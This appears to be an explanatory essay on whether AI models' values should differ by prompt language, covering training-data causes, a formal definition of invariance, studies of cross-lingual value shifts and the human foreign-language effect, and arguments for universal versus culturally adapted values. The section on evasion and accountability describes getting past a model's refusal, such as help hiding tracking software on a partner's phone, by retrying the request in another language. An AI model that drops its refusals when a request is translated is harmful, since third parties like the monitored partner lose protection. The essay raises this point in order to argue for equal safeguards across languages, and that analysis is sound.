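# When an AI system's values should differ by language and when they should stay the same

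## What it means for an AI's values to depend on language

Developers usually offer the same large language model, a computer program that generates text, to users in dozens of languages, and its behaviour can change with the language a person writes in. Replies may be warmer in one language and blunter in another. The model may refuse a request in English and fulfil it in Arabic, or favour different sides of a moral question in different languages. Some of these changes help users and others are faults, and researchers disagree about how to tell them apart.

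Suppose a user plans to leave a salaried job and put the family savings into a lunch-delivery service, and asks a model for an honest opinion of the plan. The plan is fatally flawed because each lunch costs a fifth more to cook and deliver than the customer pays, so the business loses more money as it sells more. Several people might send this same plan in Hindi, Russian, Arabic and English. The language each person writes in is the *prompt language*, and versions of a request that someone has checked to mean the same are *parallel prompts*. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), a study of 309,815 conversations with the company's Claude models, uses this example to raise the possibility that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who ask about the same business plan will come away with different impressions of its quality.

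Part of the difference may lie in the reply's *manner*, such as its form of address, its length, and whether praise comes before criticism. The Communications of the ACM column *Culture, Language, and Generative Language Models* points out that nearly everyone in nearly every culture agrees that conversation should be honest, relevant and mindful of feelings, but that cultures reconcile these aims differently. A terse reply seems rude in some places, and a wordy one seems overbearing in others. A Hindi reply that opens with respect for the user's ambition and a Russian reply that opens with the arithmetic can still give the same warning.

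Local facts may change too. A food business needs different licences in Delhi and Moscow, and wages, taxes and prices differ. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) give the example of emergency numbers. A model that gives everybody "911" is consistent, but the number is wrong for most of the world. They contrast this with questions such as what percentage of the body is water, which should have the same answer in every language.

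The remaining differences are in the model's commitments, meaning what it will assert, advise or refuse. Suppose the Russian reply says that the plan loses money on every sale and advises against quitting the job, while the Hindi reply calls the idea promising and suggests a marketing budget. Differences in law or prices would not explain this. Tests have found a similar effect when a model decides, on a user's behalf, how much money would make up for an inconvenience. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models sums from €0.10 to €1,000 and found that switching the prompt from English to another language changed their decisions more than any other alteration. The pattern did not clearly support the explanation that the models were responding to the cost of living where each language is spoken.

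The *substance* of a reply is what the AI tells, advises, gives or refuses the user, and it includes both local facts and commitments. The rule "vary the manner, keep the substance" is therefore too crude, because advice about licences should vary with local facts.

We can discuss a model's values without claiming anything about a mind. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question, and they judged this from observable replies. An *expressed value* is a consideration, such as honesty or deference, that visibly shapes the text. For example, the reply that spells out the loss on each lunch expresses candour.

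### How the differences arise

The ordinary way developers build AI models can make a model gentler in Hindi than in other languages, even if nobody writes a rule requiring it.

Differences between languages start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The usual reply to a request for advice may differ between Russian and Hindi text, and the model learns both patterns. It also sees far more text in some languages than in others. English makes up about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but about 90% of the pretraining text of Meta's Llama 2, according to Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*. Because developers rarely publish such figures, Takase and Honda had several freely downloadable models generate 100,000 passages each, with no prompt, and counted the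 languages. The share of English was much higher than in Common Crawl. English accounts for about 18% of the world's speakers, according to Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. Within English, *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) describes a bias towards the American variety.

A shortage of training data in a language hurts some abilities less than others, because much of what a model learns in one language carries over to the rest. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found that they used highly similar internal features across languages, with language-specific processing emerging only in the later layers. Researchers at Anthropic found a comparable overlap in 2025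 when they traced how Claude processed simple sentences in several languages. But the sharing is incomplete. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, studied two families of open models and found that the larger models did more of their intermediate processing in a space specific to the prompt language, and that answers diverged more between languages when this happened.

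Takase and Honda's results for Japanese give some idea of which abilities carry over between languages. Scores on translated mathematics and general-knowledge questions rose with the total computing used to train a model, whatever the language of the training text. Scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the computing used on Japanese text. The fits were fairly loose because the models came from many different developers. On that pattern, a model might do the lunch arithmetic about as well in Hindi as in English but have learned much less about how Hindi speakers break bad news.

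Fine-tuning follows pretraining, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on sample requests paired with good replies. In preference optimisation, they train it on pairs of replies where a judge has marked one as better. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured models' stances on political topics throughout both stages. Supervised fine-tuning largely set the values the models expressed. Preference optimisation seldom changed them, because the two replies in a typical pair expressed nearly the same values. The choice of samples for supervised fine-tuning mattered a lot. After training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a small Llama 3 model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. After training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, the probability of a neutral stance hardly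 changed, while that of a supportive stance rose by 0.15.

Those experiments used English data. But if two sets of English samples can give one model two different profiles, it seems likely that Hindi and Russian samples from different sources could do the same.

Fine-tuning data is also spread unevenly across languages. *mR3* (2025) draws on a large public collection of human votes on chatbot replies in 126 languages, but 52% of the votes are in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese. Other languages have so little data that *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method for languages with as few as 100 preference comparisons. For supervised fine-tuning, developers commonly fill the gap with translation. According to the Communications of the ACM column, most instruction datasets start out in North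 American English and are then machine-translated rather literally. A model trained on them may therefore give a Hindi speaker feedback that is in Hindi but follows American habits.

A Hindi reply may be softer because Hindi text contains softer feedback, because the training in candour happened mostly in English and only partly carried over, or because the Hindi samples came from a different sort of writing. Anthropic suggests that uneven quantity and composition of data may cause the differences in Claude, but it does not yet know which properties of the data are responsible.

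### Defining invariance

*Invariance* means that the model honours the same commitment whatever the prompt language, though its wording may differ. To make this precise, let x be a request and let T_a(x) and T_b(x) be its translations into languages a and b. Choose a property φ that any reply either has or lacks, such as "names the fatal flaw". The same prompt can produce different replies on different runs, so the thing to compare is the probability of φ. The model is invariant for this request and this property, with margin δ, if

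|P(φ | T_a(x)) − P(φ | T_b(x))| ≤ δ

Suppose someone sets δ at 0.05 in advance. If the reply names the flaw in 93% of Russian runs and 90% of Hindi runs, the gap is 0.03 and the model passes. If the Hindi figure is 60%, the gap is 0.33 and the model fails, because about a third of Hindi speakers miss a warning they would have got by writing in Russian.

The replies can read differently in each language. For example, 80% of the Hindi replies and 15% of the Russian ones might open with praise, and the model would still pass on the property "names the fatal flaw". The result therefore depends on which properties are on the list.

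*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, which compares whole distributions of replies. A prompt is translated from language a into language b, the model replies in b, and the reply is translated back into a. The distribution of these round-trip replies should differ from that of the model's direct replies in a by no more than a tolerance ε. The definition permits several measures of difference and allows the spread of the round-trip distribution to be adjusted before the comparison. If no adjustment is made and the measure is total variation distance, which is the largest gap in probability over all possible properties of a reply, the tolerance applies to every property at once, including "opens with praise". This strictness does little harm on quiz questions with one right answer, which are what Liu and colleagues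 tested. For advice, it would rule out differences of manner as firmly as differences of substance, so the property-by-property definition seems better there, even though someone has to choose the properties.

A model can also be invariant but wrong in every language. If the reply names the flaw in 4% of Russian runs and 3% of Hindi runs, the gap is only 0.01, but users in both languages are rarely warned and may lose their savings. Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions. When a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, answered wrongly in one language, it gave the same wrong answer in another about 44% of the time. High accuracy also complicates the comparison, since a model that is always right is automatically consistent. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore sorts pairs of answers into both correct, one correct and both incorrect, and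 then tests whether a training or prompting method makes answers more consistent when correctness is held fixed. For the business plan, it would be enough to add a minimum rate to the margin, for instance by requiring the reply to name the flaw at least 90% of the time in every language.

### Whether values vary and whether they should

As a descriptive matter, it is fairly clear by now that a model's expressed values vary by language. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages on 14 political and social topics in 16 languages. The prompts asked for the case in favour, the case against or a neutral treatment, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Prompt language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, compared with 12% for the choice of model. No language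 had a general tilt across topics, and two languages that differed on one topic could agree on another or reverse their relative positions.

However, the systematic part was small. About 88% of all the variation came from differently worded prompts within one language and topic, so a difference between a single Hindi prompt and a single Russian one may reflect phrasing more than language. The x in the definition above is therefore better read as a family of phrasings, and testing for invariance requires some statistics. All 11 models also received the same translated phrases, so part of the language effect could come from those particular translations.

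Whether values *should* vary is a normative question that measurement cannot answer. Liu and colleagues treat consistent responses in every language as the ideal. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared models' scores on a standard set of cultural dimensions in English and in Chinese. It described the differences as normal but found it "potentially concerning" that most dimensions showed none, because the models might be fitting everyone to one profile. The disagreement is partly about subject matter, since Liu and colleagues studied quiz answers and the second paper studied social attitudes. Some disagreement would remain even if both had studied the same replies.

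The word *adaptation* is best reserved for a change in behaviour made to fit the norms or circumstances of the people served, so a difference between languages that fits nobody's norms doesn't count. Amayuelas and colleagues checked whether the pattern they found across languages tracked known cultural values, and found no match beyond chance.

Language is also a poor guide to place. A Spanish speaker may be in Madrid, where the emergency number is 112, or in Mexico City, where it is 911. The *locale* is the place whose laws, services and customs bear on a request, and many locales may share one language. When Han and colleagues built their test of local knowledge, they had to pick a country for each language, and they picked Spain for Spanish. Culture can differ from both language and locale. Someone who grew up in Delhi and is opening a food business in Toronto needs Ontario's food regulations,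 may write in Hindi, and may or may not want criticism delivered the way an older relative in Delhi would deliver it.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separated the effects of language and country by giving three models the same prompts in English or the user's native language, with or without a stated country. Stating the country moved all three models strongly towards collectivist values. When the country was stated, switching from English to the native language moved Claude further towards those values but moved Google's Gemini away from them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language gives models one clear cultural signal.

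There are broadly three positions on whether a model's values should differ by language. The first is that they should be the same in every language, so that nobody gets worse advice or weaker protection because of the language they write in. Defenders of cultural adaptation answer that societies differ in what they count as respectful, helpful or harmful, and that a single standard will in practice be the standard of whoever supplied most of the training data. The third position is that a *fixed core* of commitments should hold in every language, while a *local layer* of behaviour may properly vary with language, locale or stated culture. On this view, the warning about losing money on every lunch belongs in the core, and whether the compliment comes first belongs in the local layer.

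## The case for the same values in every language

Elena and Daniel live together in Barcelona and both speak Spanish and English. Elena asks a model in Spanish whether it is acceptable to secretly read a partner's messages if you suspect an affair, and the model replies that a serious suspicion can justify a look. Daniel asks the same question in English, and the model replies that secret reading is a breach of trust whatever the suspicion, and that a worried partner should ask. The couple share a home, a legal system and a circle of friends, so locale can't explain the different answers to prompts that differ only in language.

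Five independent arguments support treating it as a fault when an AI system's values change with the language. Some of them justify much less uniformity than others.

### Whether language can be a reason

According to the irrelevance argument, whether Elena may read the messages depends on facts about the act and the people it affects, such as how strong her evidence is and what the couple have promised each other. Translating the question changes none of these facts, so the conclusion is that it should not change the answer. In *How Foreign Language Shapes Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) appeal to the same idea, which they call *description invariance*, the principle that two descriptions of the same situation should get the same judgement.

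The language of a question sometimes provides relevant information. A question in Spanish probably comes from a Spanish-speaking country, and the law on opening other people's messages varies by country. But the language is only a clue to where the user lives, and the model no longer needs it once Elena says she lives in Barcelona. Language can also be the subject of the question, as when someone asks whether a phrase is rude. A loose translation may also change the question. If one version says "looking at" a partner's phone and the other says "going through" it, a model that judges the second more harshly might be answering both correctly. None of this applies to Elena and Daniel, who sent parallel prompts from the same address. Moral relativism doesn't justify giving them different answers either, because a relativist ties the answer to a society's norms, and the couple live in the same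 society.

The argument from irrelevance is weaker than it looks in one respect, because it may not settle whether snooping is acceptable. Informed people disagree about whether a strong suspicion can justify it, so perhaps neither reply is plainly wrong. In that case, the argument only rules out telling Elena one thing and Daniel the opposite with equal confidence. A model could avoid that by telling both of them that people disagree, and why.

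### The foreign-language effect

People do not reliably apply the same values in every language. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) started from the premise that people who understand a moral dilemma should resolve it the same way in a native and a foreign language, then ran two experiments in which people did not. Both used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the participant pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, killing him but saving the five. Pushing him is the utilitarian choice, the one with the best overall outcome, while refusing is the deontological choice, the one that respects a rule, here the rule against killing.

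In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel to read the dilemma either in their native language or in one they had learned later. The share who would push was 20% in the native language and 33% in the foreign one. In the second experiment, with 725 participants, the figures were 18% and 44%. This time the researchers tested native speakers of Spanish and of English in both languages, to see whether either language carried norms that favoured pushing.

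| Share who would push | In Spanish | In English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native Spanish speakers | 19% | 47% |
| Native English speakers | 40% | 18% |

Spanish and English each raised the rate among people for whom it was the foreign language, so the cultures that go with the two languages cannot explain the result. The same participants also considered a version in which they could throw a switch to divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. About 80% said they would, whichever language they were using. If the foreign-language readers had been confused and answering at random, their figure would have been closer to 50%. However, everybody in a classroom worked in the same language, so differences between classes may have contributed to the result.

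Later work makes the effect look smaller. *Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues, 2022) pooled 91 experiments with 13,886 people. About a fifth of the experiments were on risky choices and the rest on moral dilemmas. The odds of a utilitarian or "unbiased" choice were 1.34 times as high in a foreign language. At that ratio, a native-language rate of 20% would become about 25%. The results also varied so much that a similar new study could find an odds ratio anywhere from 0.29 to 6.11, a range that includes no effect and a clear reversal. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) pooled only moral studies, with 9,672 people, and found an effect of 0.32 standard deviations for dilemmas like the footbridge. For everyday moral judgements, which would include judgements about reading a partner's messages, the effect was only 0.12 and not statistically reliable.

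Researchers also disagree about whether fluency weakens the foreign language effect. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, found a weaker effect in more proficient speakers. Del Maschio and colleagues found no such pattern, and neither did Circi and Russo (2021) in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*. Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, reviewed 57 experiments and found the effect consistent at intermediate proficiency but erratic at high proficiency. They suspect that some meta-analyses missed this pattern because of uneven measures of proficiency and low statistical power.

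It is unclear whether a bilingual person who would push only in her second language is seeing the dilemma more clearly or less. Cipolletti, McFarlane and Weissglass (2016), in *The Moral Foreign-Language Effect*, were hopeful that the effect might point to a way of making moral judgements more systematic. This view has some support outside ethics. According to the review *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), people using a foreign language are less likely to change their choice when a "70% survival" rate is restated as "30% mortality".

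But the same review reports that people judge queue-jumping, and even serious crimes, less severely in a foreign language, which is hard to see as an improvement. Geipel and colleagues asked a small group of German students to rate the wrongness of several offensive but relatively harmless acts from 0 to 9. The average rating was 4.91 in German and 3.57 in English.

Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*, argues that people using a foreign language become less responsive to moral reasons in general. Her main evidence comes from studies that measure sensitivity to rules and to consequences separately and find that both fall. To see how this could produce more pushing, suppose the pull against pushing has a strength of 10 and the pull towards it 7. If a foreign language weakens both by 40%, they fall to 6 and 4.2, and the gap shrinks from 3 to 1.8. More people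 who were close to undecided will then push, even though nobody cares more about saving the five.

This seems the better reading of the evidence so far, though the mechanism is unsettled. Many researchers think a foreign language mutes emotion. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* reports that it did, but that this did not explain the change in choices. McFarlane and Cipolletti, two of the three who had taken the hopeful view, later recommended staying agnostic about the role of emotion (McFarlane and Cipolletti Perez 2020, *Some Challenges for Research on Emotion and Moral Judgment*) and warned against advising people to make decisions in their second language.

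This dispute has limited bearing on the irrelevance argument, because people shouldn't keep both verdicts whether they judge better or worse in a foreign language. If they judge better, they should try to judge the same way in their native language, and if they judge worse, they should distrust the foreign-language verdict.

The foreign-language effect in people doesn't justify a model giving different moral answers in different languages. The effect depends on whether a language is native to the person, and a model has no native language in that sense, even if most of its training text is English. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgements of 13 open-weight models with majority judgements collected from people in each language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32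 in Hindi. If the models were adapting their answers to the values of each language's speakers, they should agree with Hindi speakers about as well as with English speakers.

### Fairness to users and to third parties

The argument from equal treatment does not depend on a theory of moral truth. A company that offers a service to the public should serve its users equally well unless a difference between them justifies doing otherwise. The language someone writes in is mostly an accident of birth and schooling, and it does not justify worse service. So an AI system should not give speakers of one language less truthful answers or less protection than speakers of another.

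Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, start from this principle and give evidence that models fall short of it. They asked five small and mid-sized open models 20 everyday advice questions in six languages, and had another model score the replies out of five. Replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew scored consistently lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. The scoring model might have been biased against Hindi text, so Jain and Chopra translated some replies between English and Hindi. English replies translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi replies translated into English. The gaps may well be smaller in the strongest current models.

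Equal treatment requires equal quality, so the content of replies can vary considerably. A user in Mexico City and a user in Barcelona are equally well served if each is told the law that applies to them. Like the definition of invariance, equal treatment also needs a minimum rate, or a company could comply by making its English replies worse.

The same content may not protect everyone equally. The 2026 review describes a study in which Chinese speakers judged flu, chickenpox and breast cancer to be less severe when they read about them in English. A health warning may therefore need firmer wording for people reading it in a second language.

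The argument for the same values in every language is strongest when a request affects someone outside the conversation. Suppose a model would refuse to help Elena get into Daniel's phone if she asked in English, but will help if she asks in Spanish. Daniel's privacy then depends on Elena's choice of language, which he had no say in and may never learn about.

### Evasion and accountability

A rule constrains people only if they cannot get out of it whenever they like. Anyone who speaks a second language or has a free translation tool can change the language of a request, so a commitment that lapses when the request is translated does not constrain the people it was meant for.

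Suppose a model refuses to explain how to hide tracking software on a partner's phone 95% of the time in English and 60% of the time in Spanish. If someone asks once in each language, and the two attempts are independent, the chance that the model refuses both times is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. Raising the Spanish rate to 95% would still leave about a 10% chance of getting an answer at least once. This argument therefore supports a high minimum refusal rate in every language. It gives no reason to object to a rate of 99% in Spanish and 95% in English.

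"Does not bind" is also a little strong, since many people never think to retry in another language, and a rule that can be evaded that way still stops them. The argument has little bearing on warmth or forms of address, which hardly anyone wants to evade. But it does apply to advice, since Elena could ask in both languages and show Daniel whichever answer suited her.

The public can hold a developer to a promise about its model only if outsiders can check whether the model complies, so the promise should mean the same thing in every language. Suppose a developer promises that its model will not help one adult secretly monitor another. If "secretly monitor" includes a single look at a phone in English but only continuous surveillance in Spanish, an auditor who tests the model in English cannot tell whether it complies in Spanish, and the developer can excuse any lapse as a difference in local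 meaning.

Strictly, this shows only that a developer should declare any differences between languages. If it announces that the model will follow a particular country's law on parents checking children's phones, an auditor can test for that. But declaring everything would take a lot of work, since twenty commitments that could each vary across 50 languages would make 1,000 separate standards to write and check. A common rule with a short list of exceptions is much easier to check, so keeping values the same across languages is a sensible default, and whoever wants an exception should have to explain why.

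### Universal rights

The last argument is that people have some moral claims simply because they are people, whatever their nationality or language. A model's replies can help someone respect or violate those claims, so the model should respect them in every language.

The main difficulty is showing that some moral claims hold for everyone. Coeckelbergh (2025) reviews several attempts in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*. One starts from the needs and interests all people share. The theologian Hans Küng proposed a minimal global ethics of dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace, and thought that religions and cultures could find shared principles through dialogue. Martha Nussbaum starts from capabilities, roughly what people must be able to do and be to live well, and allows societies to realise them differently. Another approach, which follows Thomas Hobbes, needs no moral agreement.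 Countries accept a few common rules for AI because all of them would be worse off without any. This may be the easiest approach to achieve, but it is a poor foundation for rights, because a bargain protects only the people whose interests the bargainers have reason to consider.

Coeckelbergh reports the objections to this argument that Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, that interpretations of the same right conflict, and that cultures which emphasise community may not see individual rights as important. The idea of dignity is broad enough that people have used it both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. His example of a right that carries different weight in different cultures is individual privacy, the right at issue in Daniel's case. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects privacy and correspondence from "arbitrary interference", but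 people disagree about whether it is arbitrary for a suspicious partner to look. The argument is much stronger for torture or slavery, where there is no plausible defence for a model that assists in one language and refuses in another. It supports a short list of fixed commitments but doesn't cover most of what models talk about.

### Whose values would be constant

The main objection to all five arguments is that uniform values always come from some particular group of people. A developer that sets one answer for the world will probably choose the one familiar to its staff or common in its training data. Farid and colleagues found that utilitarian reasoning dominated Qwen 3.5 27B's explanations of its moral judgements in five of six languages, a pattern they describe as Western-oriented. Coeckelbergh notes that even universalists who recognise diversity, such as Küng, are still suspected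 of ethical imperialism.

Defenders of constant values can reply that this criticism is about which values the developer chose, not whether they should be the same in every language. If critics showed that a model's strict view of privacy between partners came from American advice columns, that would be a reason to find a better view, perhaps one with more room for family obligations, rather than to give one view to Elena and the other to Daniel. The critics also seem to rely on a constant value themselves, that no culture should impose its norms on another, and presumably they want models to follow it in English as well as in Hindi.

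The reply is logically sound, since a set of values can be parochial without it following that values should vary by language. But it assumes that a less parochial set is available. That is plausible for torture. For how much privacy partners owe each other, every precise answer may be particular to some group, in which case replacing one shared answer with another only changes whose answer everyone gets. Using the same values in every language also makes mistakes more harmful, because a bad rule misleads everyone and there are no conflicting replies that might have exposed it.

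Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, whose work on information ethics Coeckelbergh discusses, hold that cultures must find common ground through continuing dialogue and that nobody can fix it in advance. Such dialogue could produce constant values, but until it happens, the developer is choosing alone. The developer can try to avoid taking sides by making the constant value very general, such as "take a partner's privacy seriously". Elena and Daniel would probably both accept that, but it would not tell them whether she may look at the phone.

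## The case for adapting values to culture

A commitment as general as "take a partner's privacy seriously" doesn't determine what to advise in a particular case, so a model has to fill in the details. Defenders of cultural adaptation think it usually does so using the norms of the society that wrote most of its training text. People elsewhere then get advice based on that society's norms in their own language, with no sign of where it came from.

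### Local language, foreign assumptions

In *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, Barkin (2026) describes an Indonesian friend who asked ChatGPT about a difficult family dispute. The friend wrote in Indonesian, and ChatGPT replied in perfect Indonesian that he should put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, considers this advice American and argues that Indonesian families tend to care more about consensus and harmony.

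Barkin then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian. One test used *malu*, usually translated as "shame". Anthropologists describe malu as more social, an awareness of one's place among other people, which someone might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models included this social side when Barkin asked for a definition, but when he used the word in a scenario without asking what it meant, all three treated it as a private emotion. One typical reply recommended self-reflection and confidence-building. Because the models already had the information, adding more facts about Indonesia to the training data might not help much. This evidence rests on Barkin's own reading of the replies.

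Other work has found that models shift their values with the language. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) reports an experiment that gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE standard psychological measures, collecting 100 responses to each measure in English and 100 in Chinese. In Chinese, both models gave more weight to relationships and relied more on the situation to explain behaviour. They were also more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" over one about "your future". This is compatible with Barkin's findings, since a model's Chinese replies can be more family-minded than its English ones but still less so than Chinese readers are. Models also have far more Chinese text to train on than Indonesian.

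If foreign assumptions enter millions of conversations, societies may come to reason alike. In an article from the University of Puget Sound, where he teaches, Barkin predicts "increasingly one kind of common sense", that of an elite, secular American. Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, argues that language models make both style and content more uniform, and so reduce what the philosopher José Medina calls "epistemic friction", the contact with different views that people need to challenge the prevailing one. Even if every Indonesian user did reasonably well by following foreign advice, the country could still lose a way of handling family conflict that nobody had chosen to give up.

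*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports an early and extreme example from 2021, in which the original GPT-3 summarised texts from several cultures. Its summary of Australia's firearm policy described the policy as a threat to liberty, and its summary of a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel was about immigration control. OpenAI had hardly fine-tuned that model, so the result is better evidence about the influence of the training text than about current systems.

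American films and television have long spread American ideas, and Barkin argues that audiences have coped because they can see where a film comes from. He cites research on Muslim viewers in northern Nigeria, who interpreted Bollywood films as support for their own Islamic values. Advice is harder to reinterpret in this way when it comes in your own language from an AI system that seems attentive and sympathetic.

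### Serving users and following local norms

Suppose Sari, a nurse in Surabaya, writes in Indonesian that her older brother expects her to pay his son's school fees, which she can't afford. A model might tell her to set a limit and tell him plainly. Or it might suggest that she first talk to an aunt he respects, and offer a smaller sum so that he isn't embarrassed in front of the family. There are two different reasons to prefer the second answer.

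Adapting to Sari's culture may serve her better. She will see her brother at every family gathering, and a blunt refusal could leave her without help she needs later. Someone who believes in a single true morality can accept this argument, because it depends only on facts about how her family is likely to react.

The other reason is that the local norm is valid, meaning that Sari really does owe her brother more than a sister in Chicago owes hers. Defending that claim requires a theory of how right and wrong could differ between places.

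The two reasons lead to different advice if Sari says she wants to live more independently of her family. If the model adapts in order to serve her, it should help her do this and be honest about the possible downsides. If it adapts because the norm is valid and binds her, it should tell her that she would be doing wrong.

Adapting a model to serve users well and adapting it because their norms are valid also lead to different behavior when someone outside the conversation could be harmed. Wong's *Making An Effort To Understand* describes a 1992 study in which Miller and Bersoff asked whether a person may steal a train ticket if there is no other way to get to a best friend's wedding. All the American respondents said it was wrong, while most of the Indian respondents said it was morally required. A developer who only wanted to serve Indian users well would have a model explain how hurt the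 friend might be, while one who thought the norm valid would have to consider letting the model recommend theft.

### More than one true morality

Moral relativism is the usual theory behind local validity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes three claims the term can cover. Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply about morality. Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. The normative claim is that people should tolerate those they disagree with. None of these establishes the others. Societies may disagree because some are mistaken, and if moral truth is relative, the duty to be tolerant may apply only to groups whose standards include it.

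David Wong, a philosopher at Duke University, defends a view called *pluralistic relativism*. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) concludes that there is a "bounded plurality" of true moralities, so that several are adequate but many are not. This view is narrower than the claim that every accepted norm is correct, which would imply that a model is right to defend slavery wherever most people approve of it.

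Wong bases his argument on the functions of morality, which are to let people cooperate without force and to help each person put conflicting motives in order. In an interview with Marshall in *The Pluralist*, he compares moralities to bridges. People invented bridges and can build them in different ways, but a bridge's purpose and materials limit which designs are good. Human nature limits moralities in a similar way. People are partly self-interested, so any adequate morality must include reciprocity, the return of good for good. It must be justifiable to the people it governs, which rules out subordinating them on the basis of falsehoods, such as the claim that a race is naturally inferior. And because disagreement never ends, it must include the value of accommodation, a willingness to stay on constructive terms with opponents.

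Within these limits, societies can rank the same values differently. Wong grew up Chinese American in the Midwest, and his mother once told him that she didn't understand the American obsession with happiness, since the most important thing was to fulfil one's responsibilities, above all to family. He half agreed. If you understand someone well enough to see that she is reasonable in ranking your values differently, it is hard to say what mistake she has made. Wong thinks the best explanation for this kind of ambivalence is that no further fact makes one order right and the other wrong.

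*Natural Moralities*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Wong's earlier book, doubts that many people feel this ambivalence, but finds it plausible that human nature limits morality without fixing its details. It also points to a rival explanation, that a single morality could include a general principle, such as "support your family", that requires different things in different circumstances. Wong replies that some differences come from a group's priorities, not only its circumstances. On either theory, Sari and a woman in Chicago could properly get different advice.

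Wong's view also gives little support to adapting values by language alone. He denies that belonging to a group is enough to subject a person to its norms, since most people absorb values from several traditions and combine them in their own way. So Sari's use of Indonesian doesn't establish which adequate morality is hers.

### One act, different meanings

Wong recalls a scene in the 1986 film *A Great Wall*. A young woman in China has learned the idea of privacy from a Chinese American relative, and she protests when her mother opens and reads her mail. The mother is baffled that she should need permission to learn what is happening in her daughter's life. They agree about what the mother did but disagree about whether it was an intrusion or ordinary parenting.

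According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher J. David Velleman holds that communities recognise different types of action, and that people's reasons depend on those types because people need to make sense to one another. Two communities may therefore not strictly disagree, because they are judging different things.

This weakens the argument that a translated question deserves the same answer because translation changes none of the relevant facts. Those facts include what an act means to the people involved, and even a perfect translation of "she reads my letters" may lead readers to picture a different act. Defenders of constant values can accept this more easily than relativism, since a model could keep one commitment, such as not humiliating people, and apply it to whatever counts as humiliating in a given place. But the daughter in the film disagrees with her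 mother about what the act means, even though they live in the same house, so local meaning doesn't settle their dispute.

*Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) turns the same idea into a proposal for AI. It starts from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's point that a wink and a twitch are the same eyelid movement, although only the wink communicates something. Geertz called a description that includes such meanings "thick". A *thick output* is a model's reply that reflects the cultural meaning of a situation, including its signals of respect and hierarchy.

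Orlowski and colleagues set three necessary conditions for cultural alignment. The model must have a representation of a specific cultural context, narrow enough for its intended use. It must be able to produce replies with layers of cultural meaning. Each reply must also fit the cues and intentions in the user's prompt. If a woman writes that she feels malu about her son's behaviour, a thin reply would correctly explain that malu means shame, while a thick reply would consider whether she is worried about the household's standing with the neighbours, if the rest of her message suggested this.

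Under the condition about prompts, cultural alignment is a property of single interactions, not of whole models. Orlowski and colleagues accept this, and say that a 90% score on questions about a culture would not show that a model reflects the culture's depth. They would use ethnographic study and user feedback instead. But they offer an argument and no experiment, and many prompts contain few cues. If Sari writes only two lines, the model has to guess her family's customs or ask about them. Asking seems better whenever her answer would change the advice.

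### The decolonial argument and self-determination

In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), IBM researcher Kush Varshney is mainly concerned with who decides a model's values. Varshney argues that colonial rule changed the moral beliefs of colonised peoples, and that AI companies repeat this when they treat a Western moral outlook as universal and give other communities no way to change it. Aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty are so general that the company still decides whom to help and what counts as harm, even if the aims themselves look beyond dispute.

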